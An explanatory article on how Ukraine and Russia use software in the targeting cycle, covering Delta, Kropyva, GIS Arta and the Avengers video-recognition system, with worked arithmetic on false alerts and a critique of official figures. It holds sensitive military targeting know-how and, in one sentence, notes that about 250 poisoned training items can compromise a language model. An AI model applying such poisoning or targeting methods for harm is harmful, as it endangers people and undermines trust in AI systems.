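# Artificial intelligence in the Ukraine war beyond drones, and whether it shifts the balance between states

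## The war, the targeting cycle and what counts as AI

Russia and Ukraine both use artificial intelligence (AI) in the war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The best-known use is onboard software that steers a drone onto its target. Other software, used further back in command posts, sorts drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio traffic, marks possible targets, and helps officers choose what to strike and with which weapon. Soldiers, companies and scholars disagree about how much this command-post software matters, and especially about whether it shifts the balance of power, meaning the distribution of states' ability to defeat or coerce one another.

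In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and began backing an armed conflict in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east. On 24 February 2022 its forces attacked the rest of the country. They failed to take Kyiv and left the north within about six weeks, and that autumn Ukraine recovered most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. A Ukrainian offensive in the south stalled in the summer of 2023. Russia then advanced slowly in the Donbas for two years, with heavy casualties. Cheap drones meanwhile changed the fighting. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, estimates that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and over 70% in 2025.

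The front is barely moving in early December 2026. Russia's net gain in November was just under 20 square kilometres, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the war daily (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*). A Russian push at the Donbas town of Dobropillia has so far failed to break through, according to Meduza (2026, *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle*). The air war is much heavier. Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones at Ukraine in November, according to the blog Owl Insight (2026, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*). Ukraine answers with deep strikes, which are attacks on targets far behind the front. Oil and gas sites made up nearly half of the targets that the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi recorded for the month (2026, *Deep Strikes in November*).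 US-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough. As of 4 December, the next round had no date and Kyiv had come under attack every day for a week (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*).

### One howitzer, six steps

To destroy a target its gunners cannot see, an army has to find it, determine its position, track it, choose a weapon, strike, and assess the result. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, and the neutral name is the targeting cycle. For example, a Russian crew might hide a howitzer, a gun that lobs shells fifteen or twenty kilometres, under the branches of one of the narrow tree lines that divide the fields of southern and eastern Ukraine.

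Someone first has to notice the gun. Before software helped, an observer saw the muzzle flash through binoculars, a drone pilot spotted the barrel among branches on a screen, or a radio operator wrote down a conversation about shells. An analyst at headquarters read these reports one by one. Nobody can now read or watch all the surveillance data Ukraine processes, which Kostiuk and colleagues put at tens of terabytes a day.

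The gun crew then needed coordinates. The observer took a compass bearing, estimated the distance and read a grid reference off a paper map, or compared the drone picture with the map by eye. Tree lines look much alike from the air, and an error of two hundred metres puts the shells in an empty field.

Tracking means checking that the gun is still there and is not a dummy, which both armies set out. Crews expect return fire, so they move after a few rounds. An observer had to keep watching and reporting, while the pencil mark on the headquarters map stayed long after the howitzer had driven off.

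Choosing a weapon took the most discussion. An officer had to decide whether the howitzer was worth the shells, which battery was in range and free, what ammunition it had, and whether Ukrainian troops or civilians were close by. The questions went by radio or telephone from the observer up to headquarters and down to the guns, and someone wrote them out again at each stop. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Armor, a Ukrainian program for tank units and artillery, is meant to cut this coordination from more than 25 minutes to between five and seven. Those figures describe a goal rather than a measured average, but they give an idea of how long coordination took.

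For the strike, the crew worked out the barrel angle and the size of the propellant charge from printed tables, correcting for wind, air temperature and barrel wear. The first shell usually missed. The observer radioed how far off it had landed, and the crew fired again. Tablet programs now do these calculations. Some also correct for the propellants of different donor countries, a real problem for an army that fires shells from many suppliers.

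The last step is to find out what the strike did. In the past, an artillery observer reported what he could see through the smoke, and his report determined whether the battery fired again. Ukrainian software for drone video now lets staff tag a target and reconstruct the order of events after a strike. The side that fired often cannot see the result, so damage reports are valuable to it. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 2, 2026* (Noonan, 2026) opens with a warning from ISW that somebody was impersonating its staff by email to collect reports of damage from Russian strikes.

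The steps follow one another, so the detection-to-strike time, from first sight to first impact, is the sum of their times. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to locate and check the howitzer, 25 to agree on a battery by radio, and 5 to aim, fire and land a shell, for a total of 40. Cutting the radio calls to 6 minutes reduces the total to 21. Cutting only the locating and checking, even to zero, reduces it to 30. A howitzer crew that leaves within 25 minutes of being seen survives if the strike takes 40 or 30 minutes, but not if it takes 21. So if the delay is in the radio calls, a very fast image-recognition program may save no useful time, while a plain messaging tool may save a great deal.

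### Four kinds of software with one name

Reports of the war call nearly any program used in these steps AI, so the term covers at least four different things. Kostiuk and colleagues observe that Ukrainians use it for a set of narrow tools that sort data or guide a drone over the last few hundred metres, and that some of the guidance tools only follow contrast in the image and involve no trained model. Yet their study lists Delta, the Ukrainian armed forces' shared map, as an AI tool without separating the map from the models that now run alongside it.

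A shared digital map stores reports from people and sensors and shows them to everyone with access, but makes no estimates of its own. An observer places a symbol on the map at a tree line, and a battery ten kilometres away sees it seconds later. The map misleads when somebody enters a wrong position or forgets to delete an old one, and it is useless to a unit that has lost its connection.

Fixed matching rules are instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, if the target is a howitzer, the software proposes the nearest battery that has it in range and has shells left. Armies have used this kind of software since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026); the early versions used decision trees, which are branching series of if-then questions. The same input always gives the same answer, and an officer can check why. The rules work badly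 in situations the programmer did not foresee, such as when the nearest battery is about to move.

Developers train a recognition model on thousands of images in which people have marked the howitzers and trucks, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match the human ones. For a new video frame, the model returns a label and a score. It can miss a gun under a type of netting that was absent from the training images, or label a fallen trunk as a barrel. When targets are rare, even a low error rate can make most alerts false. Suppose that 10 frames in 10,000 contain a howitzer, and that the model flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real. A person has to check every alert, but that is still far fewer frames than 10,000.

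Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text by predicting what comes next. An officer can type a question, such as which guns have fired on a village since yesterday, and read the answer in a sentence. The typical failure is a fluent sentence that does not match the underlying reports. Wood and colleagues also raise a security problem, citing research in which about 250 planted items in the training data were enough to compromise a model. They hold that everything a language model writes is fabrication, which often happens to be true. Their case does not need such a strong claim. Whether or not it is right, an officer needs access to the original reports to check the answer.

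*Stop Saying "AI"* surveys military software, from target selection to aircraft maintenance and office work, and argues that a criticism of one kind of system often fails to apply to another. Facial recognition may misidentify people because of how they look, while a program that transcribes and summarises intercepted Russian speech may flag a harmless expression in a dialect it handles badly. A system's purpose matters as well as its technique. When a program sorts intelligence, the analyst still does most of the judging, but a program that proposes targets may lead people to hand over the decision itself, even if the two programs make identical errors. Autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated, mainly raise the question of whether they work reliably. Wood and colleagues therefore want researchers and regulators to name the system they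 mean and avoid the word AI as far as they can.

Their working definition, taken from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, supports this point more strongly than they state it. It requires that a system learn from data and improve its own behaviour. Neither an ordinary shared map nor a fixed matching rule meets that definition, although both probably account for some of the speed that commentators credit to AI.

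A single product can combine several of these kinds of software. Palantir, an American data company, describes its MetaConstellation as combining recognition models, alerts triggered by rules the user writes, and a window for questions in plain language. It is therefore more useful to classify software by the function it performs at a given step than by product name. A commander who uses all four kinds at once experiences a single faster cycle, and measuring that whole cycle is a fair way to study the effect on battles. However, it does not show what caused the effect or which other states could achieve it. A state with competent programmers and enough tablets can build a shared map, but a good recognition model also requires a large stock of labelled battlefield images, which few states have.

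### Who supplies the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from people with a stake in them, most obviously the two governments. Meduza describes Kyiv and Moscow as each trying to convince Washington that it is winning, and their statistics serve that end. Ukraine's General Staff estimated 68,104 Russian losses in November. As EconoTimes notes in *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026), its bulletins do not separate the dead from other losses. Smart and Pfarrer describe the same number as killed or seriously wounded, which is more than the bulletins establish. Russia's defence ministry publishes the number of drones it claims to have shot down, 15,848 in November by Owl Insight's account, but not the number that got through, so nobody can work out a success rate. A ministry's figure for how quickly its software finds a tank should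 likewise be checked for who did the counting and what they left out.

Independent counts can also disagree. ISW had Russia slightly ahead in November, but Kostenko (2026) reported in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, on the Ukrainian site DSnews, that Ukraine had retaken 88 square kilometres and that November was the fourth month of 2026 in which Russia lost ground on balance. The counts depend heavily on how mapmakers treat fields that small groups of soldiers have slipped into but nobody firmly holds.

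Companies that supply Ukraine want customers, and the war lets them prove their products. Palantir gave Ukraine its software for free, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. The Ukrainian government has a similar interest, since it presents the country as a laboratory where firms can test their systems in combat. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. When they describe what MetaConstellation does, they write that Palantir "claims" it, because their source is the company's product page.

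Reporters who spend time with a unit can watch the screens and hear officers argue, which they could not do from press releases. But the unit decides whom to admit and when, and military rules prevent reporters from publishing locations and many failures. After a strike, they can seldom check what was at the location marked on the map.

Think-tank researchers interview more people and compare what they hear. The Ifri study draws on soldiers, manufacturers, officials and volunteers. It acknowledges that some companies refused to take part or share technical data, and that lessons about drones and AI can go out of date within weeks. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, supported the work, and the lessons are addressed to NATO. Some of the boldest statements rest on little evidence. For the prediction that strategic advantage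 now depends on who first integrates AI on a mass scale, Kostiuk and colleagues cite an interview with one drone platoon commander. Elsewhere they describe AI in this war as mainly an accelerator, with people keeping control of lethal decisions, a more modest finding that has wider support in their material.

Exercises have one advantage over all of these, because an umpire knows where every vehicle is and can count the ones a system missed. Ukraine tested Delta this way before the invasion, at the multinational exercises Sea Breeze and Rapid Trident. However, the organisers choose the scenario and may want to justify a purchase. The command post is also not under fire, so a good result in an exercise is better evidence that the software can find a howitzer than that a tired crew with a jammed radio will hit it.

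## Shared battlefield maps: Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta

Choosing a target requires knowing where both sides' troops are and what they are doing, which armies call situational awareness. In a 2026 article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, the journalist David Kirichenko compares Ukraine's main system, Delta, with the British air operations rooms of the Battle of Britain, where staff combined reports from radar, observers and gun batteries into one picture. Few people outside those rooms could see that picture, and fewer could correct it, whereas a Ukrainian drone crew can read and update Delta's map on a phone.

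### Volunteers, NATO money and a reluctant army

Ukraine began building such software because it was losing the artillery war in the Donbas. Russian guns could overwhelm a position within fifteen minutes of detecting it and caused 80% of Ukrainian losses at the time, according to Cooper, in *….and now something entirely different…*. After years of low funding, Ukraine's defence ministry was ready to accept help from volunteers.

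From 2014, the volunteer group Aerorozvidka experimented with small drones to find targets for the artillery. The drones improved on binoculars, but their reports still reached the guns through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often left by the time anyone could fire. This account comes from the group's co-founder, Yaroslav Honchar, in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from Ukrainian command posts. The volunteers wrote Delta to shorten the chain. At first it was a digital map on which a crew could pin a target for others to see. The CEPA article dates its start to 2015, while the Ifri study by Kostiuk and colleagues gives 2017. The dates probably differ because Delta grew out of several earlier tools.

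NATO paid for some of the early work through a trust fund. Honchar says the alliance hoped to draw Ukraine towards its doctrine of fast coordination between forces. The Ukrainian army was less keen, and for years most of it kept using paper maps and radios. Its commander, Ruslan Khomchak, disbanded the Aerorozvidka unit, and the army was restoring it only in October 2021, according to an article that Kostiuk and colleagues cite.

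Four months later Russian columns were approaching Kyiv, and Honchar was working in a headquarters inside the nearly encircled city. He entered incoming intelligence into Delta, including tips from residents who had watched tanks pass their houses, and looked for weak points in the Russian advance. Ukrainian troops attacked those points within days. Honchar believes Delta showed how a clearer view of the battlefield can help defeat a much larger force. But he helped create the software, and Russian supply failures and Ukrainian artillery also contributed to the retreat, so his account cannot establish how much Delta mattered. Its use at Kyiv may have been quite limited. The Japan Times (2022) reported in November that Delta had hardly been used in battle when the military sent it to the southern front that August.

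Russian strikes on command posts then did much to spread Delta, because they forced officers to disperse, and a dispersed staff needs a map it can open anywhere. On 4 February 2023 the government approved Delta for the armed forces and allowed it to run on servers outside the country, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023). In the same year a development centre inside the defence ministry took over the system from Aerorozvidka. The ministry adopted it for the whole defence sector, including the border guard and police, in August 2024. A year later the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, signed a further decree to introduce it at all levels and promised that it would become "the only source for all data exchange", as the defence publisher Janes reported. The repeated orders suggest that many units had kept using other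 systems.

### One sighting on the map

Méheut and Konovalova watched an assault regiment work from an underground command post on the eastern front. Recognition software was drawing coloured frames on live drone video, and a red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer typed in the soldier's coordinates, which marked him with a diamond on the maps of all units in the area. Within minutes three attack drones were in the air. After the first missed, the officer sent the coordinates and footage of the miss to two more units, whose drone crews could try next without needing a long description over the radio.

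In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the command that supports Ukraine, describes how operators check the software's detections. An operator may have thirty video feeds on screen. When the software flags a probable vehicle, the operator looks at the picture and labels the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, perhaps "howitzer", perhaps just "car" or "unknown". The operator then publishes it to a map layer that users can switch on or off. The entry includes the coordinates, time, image, source and operator's name, so a strike crew that wonders whether the vehicle has moved can write directly to the person who saw it.

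Radio intercepts and civilian reports reach the map less directly, through intelligence staff who collect and enter them along with satellite images, radar data and messages that citizens send to chatbots. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter that summarises a 2025 report by the Ukrainian security expert Kateryna Aniskina, Delta converts each entry into a standard format that leaves no room for interpretation. This usefully ensures that every reader sees the same thing, but it does not correct errors in the original report, such as a villager mistaking a lorry for a rocket launcher.

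Several weak reports can together reveal a target. An electronic warfare team may recognise a transmitter where a video analyst has seen only tracks in the grass. Soldiers described one case to Méheut and Konovalova in which scattered sightings that each meant little revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew when combined. The soldiers credit the software with combining them, but an officer looking at all the reports on one map could have done the same. The case is therefore good evidence that sharing data helps, but only weak evidence that AI does.

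The map also keeps a record of each target. Another officer clicked on the marker of a Russian howitzer and saw when it was first spotted, which Ukrainian units had attacked it and how often. A new crew can then avoid wasting drones on a wreck or repeating a failed tactic. Data is never deleted from Delta, according to Kateryna Bondar's 2024 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, so staff can also trace how a whole sector has changed.

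Much of the time saved comes from letting people work in parallel. Suppose an analyst needs six minutes to identify a vehicle, an electronic warfare team four minutes to check its radio signals, and a strike crew five minutes to work out whether it can reach the spot. The job takes fifteen minutes if each waits for the one before, but six if all three start when the marker appears. Andreasen adds that the commander responsible for the area must already have authority to strike, which software cannot provide. An army that installed Delta but still sent each decision to a distant headquarters would lose most of the gain.

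### Kropyva, the gunner's tablet

Kropyva, Ukrainian for "nettle", came from another volunteer association, Army SOS, which asked the military what it needed and had a working Android program within months. When an observer marks an enemy position on a tablet, the program sends it to nearby gun crews and helps them fire on it together.

It is built around a ballistic calculator. The crew enters its own position, the target, the shell and the weather, and the program returns the direction and angle of the barrel. Small errors in the shell's starting speed cause large misses. In the textbook formula, which ignores air resistance, range grows with the square of that speed, so a worn barrel that reduces it by 1% drops the shell about 2% short, or 300 metres at a range of 15 kilometres. Real programs also correct for drag, weather and the type of propellant. These calculations use only physics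 and arithmetic, with nothing learned from data.

UNITED24 Media, a government-run outlet, reports nearly 200,000 installations of Kropyva in *Ukraine's Secret Weapon, 'Kropyva' Software*. Soldiers have found other uses for it, such as marking minefields so that medical teams can plan a safe route. Army SOS has raised money for a command-post version that shows data from front-line tablets on a large screen, according to Militarnyi's *Volunteers to provide 100 Kropyva command and control systems*.

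Kropyva's main advantage is that its map works without a connection. The same design has a weakness, because data moves quickly within a battalion but does not reach neighboring battalions. Ukraine's Arms Monitor calls Kropyva the standard software that everyone has, and reports that developers of other programs adapt theirs to it because it is so widely used. Official orders back the use of Delta, but gunners adopted Kropyva first.

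### GIS Arta and the choice of gun

GIS Arta has a narrower job, deciding which gun should fire at a target. Kostiuk and colleagues treat it and Kropyva as a single development, but New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) traces it to a different author, Yaroslav Sherstyuk, a self-taught programmer serving as an artillery officer. In 2013 he wrote a ballistic calculator called ArtOS, which GIS Arta grew from. When Russia seized Crimea, he withdrew ArtOS from the Android app store, and the Ukrainian military began distributing it to its artillery units.

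GIS Arta is compared to Uber because artillery batteries mark themselves as available, as drivers do. Observers, drones and radars supply targets. When a user selects one, the program highlights the batteries in range and matches the target with a suitable weapon and ammunition. If the target is a parked lorry and the nearby weapons are a mortar that cannot reach it, a howitzer already firing at something else, and a free howitzer with shells left, the program offers the lorry to the free howitzer. It can also assign guns in different places to the same target, so that their shells arrive together and no single position draws all the return fire.

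New America puts the time from acquiring a target to assigning the fire mission at 30 to 45 seconds at best. This doesn't include finding the target, aiming the gun or the shell's flight. The matching of targets to guns follows fixed rules and needs an up-to-date list of guns and ammunition. If a battery doesn't report that it has run out of ammunition, it will be assigned targets it cannot fire on.

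### Which parts are AI

Most of what soldiers do in these three systems involves no trained model. The table covers Delta's main parts and the two artillery programs, Kropyva and GIS Arta. The descriptions of Delta's parts come from Bondar, Kostiuk and colleagues, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

| Program or module | What people do with it | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Delta Monitor | Read and edit the layered map | Ordinary |
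| Mission Control | Schedule drone flights so that crews do not jam one another | Ordinary |
| UA DroneID | Check whether a drone is friendly | Ordinary |
| Target Hub | Follow a target from first report to confirmed result | Ordinary |
| Element | Exchange encrypted messages | Ordinary |
| Vezha | Watch and mark up live drone video | Ordinary, though AI scans its feeds |
| Avengers | Receive alerts about probable vehicles in video | Trained recognition model |
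| Help assistant | Ask how to use Delta | AI chatbot |
| Kropyva | Map positions and calculate fire | Ordinary |
| GIS Arta | Match a target with a gun | Fixed rules |

The AI label also covers tools that play no part in finding targets, such as Delta's help assistant. It answers questions such as how to draw a route on the map, using only approved material about the system. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users* that the assistant handles about a quarter of queries sent through Delta's web window and has cut requests to human support there by about 27%. Commanders are due to test a different assistant, SPECTR, when they plan attacks.

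Another model began as a way to study where endangered birds gather and in what numbers. Talia Beech, a technical adviser at NATO's Allied Command Transformation, developed it and has since applied it to the movements of Russian forces. In June 2026 engineers were still integrating it into Delta, so it had not yet helped anyone at the front.

More than 200,000 members of Ukraine's defence forces use Delta, according to the same announcement, NATO's Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026). This is the best recent figure for Delta's size. Two years earlier, the developers were aiming for 100,000 users. The figure does not separate users who add reports from those who only view them.

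Shmyhal said in August 2025 that forces using Delta were destroying more than 2,000 targets a day. Kohanets's *AI-Powered Battle Network* reports that in October he put the total since launch at more than 130,000 targets verified as destroyed or damaged. At 2,000 a day, reaching 130,000 would take 65 days, and the two statements were 63 days apart. The figures are therefore consistent only if "launch" means the August decree or if they count different things. Neither figure measures how many of those targets Ukraine would have hit without Delta.

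### How the map goes wrong

Keeping Delta's data abroad protects the servers from Russian missiles but leaves front-line users dependent on an internet connection. Most of that connectivity comes from Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX, and Kostiuk and colleagues warn about relying on a single provider. Bondar noted in 2024 that weak connections caused difficulties. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology charity Dignitas, told Kirichenko that both Delta and Kropyva can work offline, which she said gives them an advantage over Palantir's tools. These accounts are compatible, because a saved map still shows known positions such as trenches when the connection fails, but not vehicles that have just arrived.

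Besides cutting communication links, Russian transmitters disrupt satellite navigation by drowning out the signal or sending false coordinates. Kostiuk and colleagues report that this has degraded the tracking of Ukraine's own troops. An error on a shared map reaches everyone using it at once, whereas one on a paper map misleads a single headquarters. If the shared map shows a friendly unit in the wrong place, that unit may come under fire from its own side.

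Duplicate markers are hard to remove. Suppose two drone crews film the same howitzer and each misplaces it by up to 100 metres. Their markers may lie 200 metres apart in one tree line. An officer who leaves both on the map may have a battery fire at an empty spot, but merging them would erase a gun if there were really two. In 2024 Ukrainian personnel were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, according to Bondar, a total that must include many repeated sightings. Andreasen wants US units that train with such a system to practise with duplicate reports, outdated tracks, decoys and conflicting labels.

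Each additional user also gives attackers another way into these systems. Artem Palyutin of Army SOS admits that Russians have at times taken information from Kropyva, and says his side breaks into Russian systems as well. Each Kropyva user has a separate login and sees only what his role requires, and the program can erase itself if an unauthorized person gets hold of it. Delta requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, and allied specialists regularly try to break into it to find weaknesses. Soldiers often run these programs on their own or donated phones. The ministry built a sealed, remotely erasable compartment for military apps on such phones, but using it was still voluntary in 2024.

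The least technical weakness of these maps is that some units do not enter what they know. In 2022 only some brigades used Delta, so soldiers shared information between apps by sending screenshots, which have no history and cannot be updated. Aniskina's 2025 report still described a "software zoo", with soldiers running several programs on separate devices, and too few trained communications specialists. Delta can print maps for staff who prefer paper, but that does not get their own reports into the system. An empty area on a shared map may mean that no enemy is there or that nobody has reported one, and users cannot tell which unless they know who has been watching it.

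### The American attempt at one network

The United States has wanted a similar system for decades. The current version, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is meant to connect the sensors and weapons of every service, and of allies, in one network. In a 2024 CSIS paper, Bondar contrasted the Pentagon's centrally managed plan with Delta, which grew from a single useful map. She compared Delta to Amazon, which started with books and then expanded. Ukrainian developers could add a module when soldiers asked for one, and they released more than 30 updates in 2022.

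In May 2026 Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate armed services committee that Delta was "absolutely incredible" and that it connects every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. Of the American equivalent he said, "Ours does not." He was right about the US Army but overstated how much Delta connects. Kropyva and Delta exchange data, but in 2024 they were not fully integrated, and Ukraine's air defenders mostly work in a separate system called Virazh.

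Andreasen's description of a US unit clarifies what Driscoll meant. A drone crew watches its own screen and reports a position by voice or chat. Someone enters it in the command-post system, someone else may develop it in an intelligence system, and a third person types it into the program that directs artillery. If one of these systems runs on a classified network, the company commander or an ally may have no access to the result. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps find targets, comes closest to Delta, but in Andreasen's experience it has not served front-line crews as well.

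Andreasen also reports that a platoon-sized Ukrainian unit using Delta stopped an American armoured brigade during a recent exercise in Germany. But the Ukrainians had practised drone and jamming crews and commanders with authority to act, so the exercise cannot show what the brigade would have gained from the software alone. Andreasen wants the US Army to license Delta now, though he acknowledges it would need security checks, its own hosting and connections to American systems.

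Germany is further along. Its army tested Delta in October 2026 (Safronov, 2026, *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System*), and by 24 November the German and Ukrainian defence ministers had signed a letter of intent that would make Germany the first foreign country with access. A separate agreement must still settle the terms. Germany would receive no Ukrainian combat data, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*), so its army would have to fill the map from its own sensors.

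Other countries are also waiting for Delta, according to *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system* (Allison, 2026). Serhii Zahriichuk, chief technology officer of the centre that develops Delta, told Allison that Ukraine plans to share the source code with partners, who could add their own features. He expects the first handover in 2027, and expects early foreign users to test the system before they rely on it.

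## Recognising targets in video, radio traffic and faces

Ukraine collects more drone video than people can watch, so recognition software searches it first and flags moments for them to check. Delta's developers began adding such software in 2024, starting with video and text, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*. Related models now search recorded speech, written reports, engine noise and photographs of faces.

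### How a model learns to box a howitzer

A labeller opens a frame of drone footage, draws a rectangle around each vehicle and picks a name for it from a fixed list. An untrained model draws rectangles more or less at random. For each training frame, a program measures how far the model's rectangles and names differ from the labeller's, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference. Developers repeat this many times over all the labelled frames.

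Developers usually compare the model's box with the labeller's by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 50 high, but the model's sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, which gives 0.67. Developers commonly count anything above 0.5 as a hit.

Each detection has a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score mainly ranks the detections, and the software shows only those above a threshold that someone has chosen. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the label is right eight times in ten unless the developers have checked the scores against real outcomes.

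The model learns to recognise a Russian lorry from whatever features tended to accompany that label in its training images, not from a written description. On the Hornet, a strike drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy, the software can use details such as black military number plates, vehicle tracks and painted V and Z markings, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). The operator then confirms or rejects the suggested target. A model that relies heavily on painted letters will do worse once crews stop painting them.

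### Avengers and Vezha

Ukraine's main recognition system, Avengers, runs on the video that drone crews stream into Vezha, Delta's video service. Volunteers started it in 2022, when Russian columns were moving along main roads, and trained the first models on footage from roadside cameras. After Russia left the north, the fighting moved to places without such cameras. A tank filmed from high above looks little like one filmed from the roadside, so the team had to collect new footage. This history comes from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers.

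The defence ministry had too few people to label the footage, so volunteers and private firms helped, following common rules that the Avengers team wrote. The team also set aside footage for testing so that a model could not score well by memorising particular clips. For a given Russian tank, the test set includes examples in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. Several small models, each for one kind of drone or for satellite images, did better in the tests than a single large one.

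The collection had grown to 5 million labelled frames by August 2026, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Some show a driver swerving or a soldier jumping to avoid a drone (UNITED24 Media, *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*). Yurii Myronenko, then a deputy defence minister, said in Macaulay's (2026) *Inside Ukraine’s plans to become a global military data hub* that staff choose samples from both daylight and infrared cameras to cover different weather and times of day.

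Companies can train their own models on this footage through the Avengers Labs platform, without taking the footage away. A drone maker can ask for frames that match its drone's camera and flying height. Up to 12 British arms firms are due to get access, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026). A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on aerial targets.

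In live use, Avengers scans the connected streams in the background, including ones nobody is watching. Vezha lists feeds showing fighting or heavy movement above those showing empty fields. Several people can watch one stream and log events together. After a flight, the team reruns the software only on the hardest footage, such as blurred or high-altitude video, because the computing is expensive and people can read clear, low-altitude video themselves.

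An operator checks each alert before it goes on the map, and at the time of the CSIS study people still did most of the classifying and logging. Avengers also scans footage after strikes to confirm damage. Macaulay reports that the results feed a cost-per-kill measure, which helps decide how much money drone makers and units receive. If the software counted a burnt-out wreck as a new kill, the error could affect funding as well as the map.

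### What the ministry's numbers measure

In 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that Avengers could find 70% of enemy vehicles in video and needed 2.2 seconds to detect one (*Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*). That is quick enough for a parked howitzer and probably for a moving lorry. The 2.2 seconds cover only the software's part, and a person must still check the detection before the choice of weapon and the strike.

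The 70% is harder to interpret, because the ministry's wording has changed. The figure first meant the share of vehicles the software found. In October 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, spoke of 70% "accuracy" on unique pieces of equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*, which could also mean the share of alerts that are correct. By August 2026 the claim was 70% of "all enemy targets", by day and night, though night detection had been in development ten months earlier. The software has taken on harder work since 2025, so it may have improved even though the figure hasn't changed, or the ministry might be repeating an old result.

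Even the clearest version of the claim can overstate the share of vehicles found, because the total includes only vehicles that a person eventually recognised in the video. A howitzer hidden so well that neither software nor people noticed it does not count as a miss. None of these announcements gives a false alarm rate.

The best-known count is older. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* credits Avengers with detecting 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week in footage from drones and fixed cameras. NV's *Ukraine uses AI tools to identify Russian equipment* (2024) dates the claim to 23 September 2024 and gives the figure as "up to" 12,000. Two drones that film the same lorry may produce two detections, so this is not a count of separate vehicles. The weekly figure is equivalent to about 52,000 detections a month,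 less than a tenth of the 600,000 enemy objects that Ukrainian personnel were adding to Delta each month that year. The two counts may include different things, but the gap suggests that people and other sources still supplied most of the objects on the map.

The volume of video has since grown, from more than 50,000 streams a month in 2025 to more than 100,000 in August 2026, according to the ministry. A higher weekly total of detections would not by itself show that the software had improved, because twice as much video should produce more detections anyway.

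### Why most alerts can be false

If a model again finds 90% of the frames with a vehicle and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and 50 frames in 10,000 show a vehicle, an analyst receives 45 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Fewer than a third of the alerts are real, even though the model classifies about 99% of all frames correctly.

The proportion depends on how common vehicles are in the video. Keep the same software and change only that number:

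| Frames with a vehicle, out of 10,000 | Found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% |

An alert is more likely to be right where there is more activity, so the same model can seem excellent above a busy supply road and nearly useless above quiet fields. Testing it on footage chosen because it shows tanks will also make it look better than it is. Vezha reduces the problem by prioritising active feeds, which directs analysts to the video where alerts are more reliable.

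A stricter threshold also makes alerts more reliable, but it causes the software to miss more vehicles. If the software finds 80% of the 50 vehicles and raises false alarms on only 0.2% of the rest, two thirds of its 60 or so alerts are real, but it misses ten vehicles instead of five. The better setting depends on the job. A staff checking whether artillery has arrived in a sector may accept many false alerts, while a drone crew with two munitions left may not.

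A system that raises many false alerts can still save analysts time. If the 10,000 frames were taken one second apart, watching them would take nearly three hours. Checking 145 alerts at ten seconds each would take about 24 minutes. The gain shrinks if tired analysts start dismissing or accepting alerts without looking.

False alarms in real video also repeat from frame to frame. A fallen trunk that resembles a gun barrel in one frame resembles it in the next, so requiring a detection in two successive frames helps little, though it would remove nearly all false alarms if they were random. A view from another angle or from an infrared camera is more useful.

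### Decoys, netting and snow

Inflatable tanks and dummy guns can fool recognition models because the models compare appearances. A good dummy gun gets the label "howitzer", perhaps with a high score. Bondar's paper lists among its main findings that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that fool the eye, but its list of obstacles includes decoys that confuse both the algorithms and the operators. Both can be true at different times, because software trained on many labelled dummies may catch them until the other army builds a different kind. Developers then need new footage. Infrared cameras can also help, because they can show whether a vehicle's engine has run recently.

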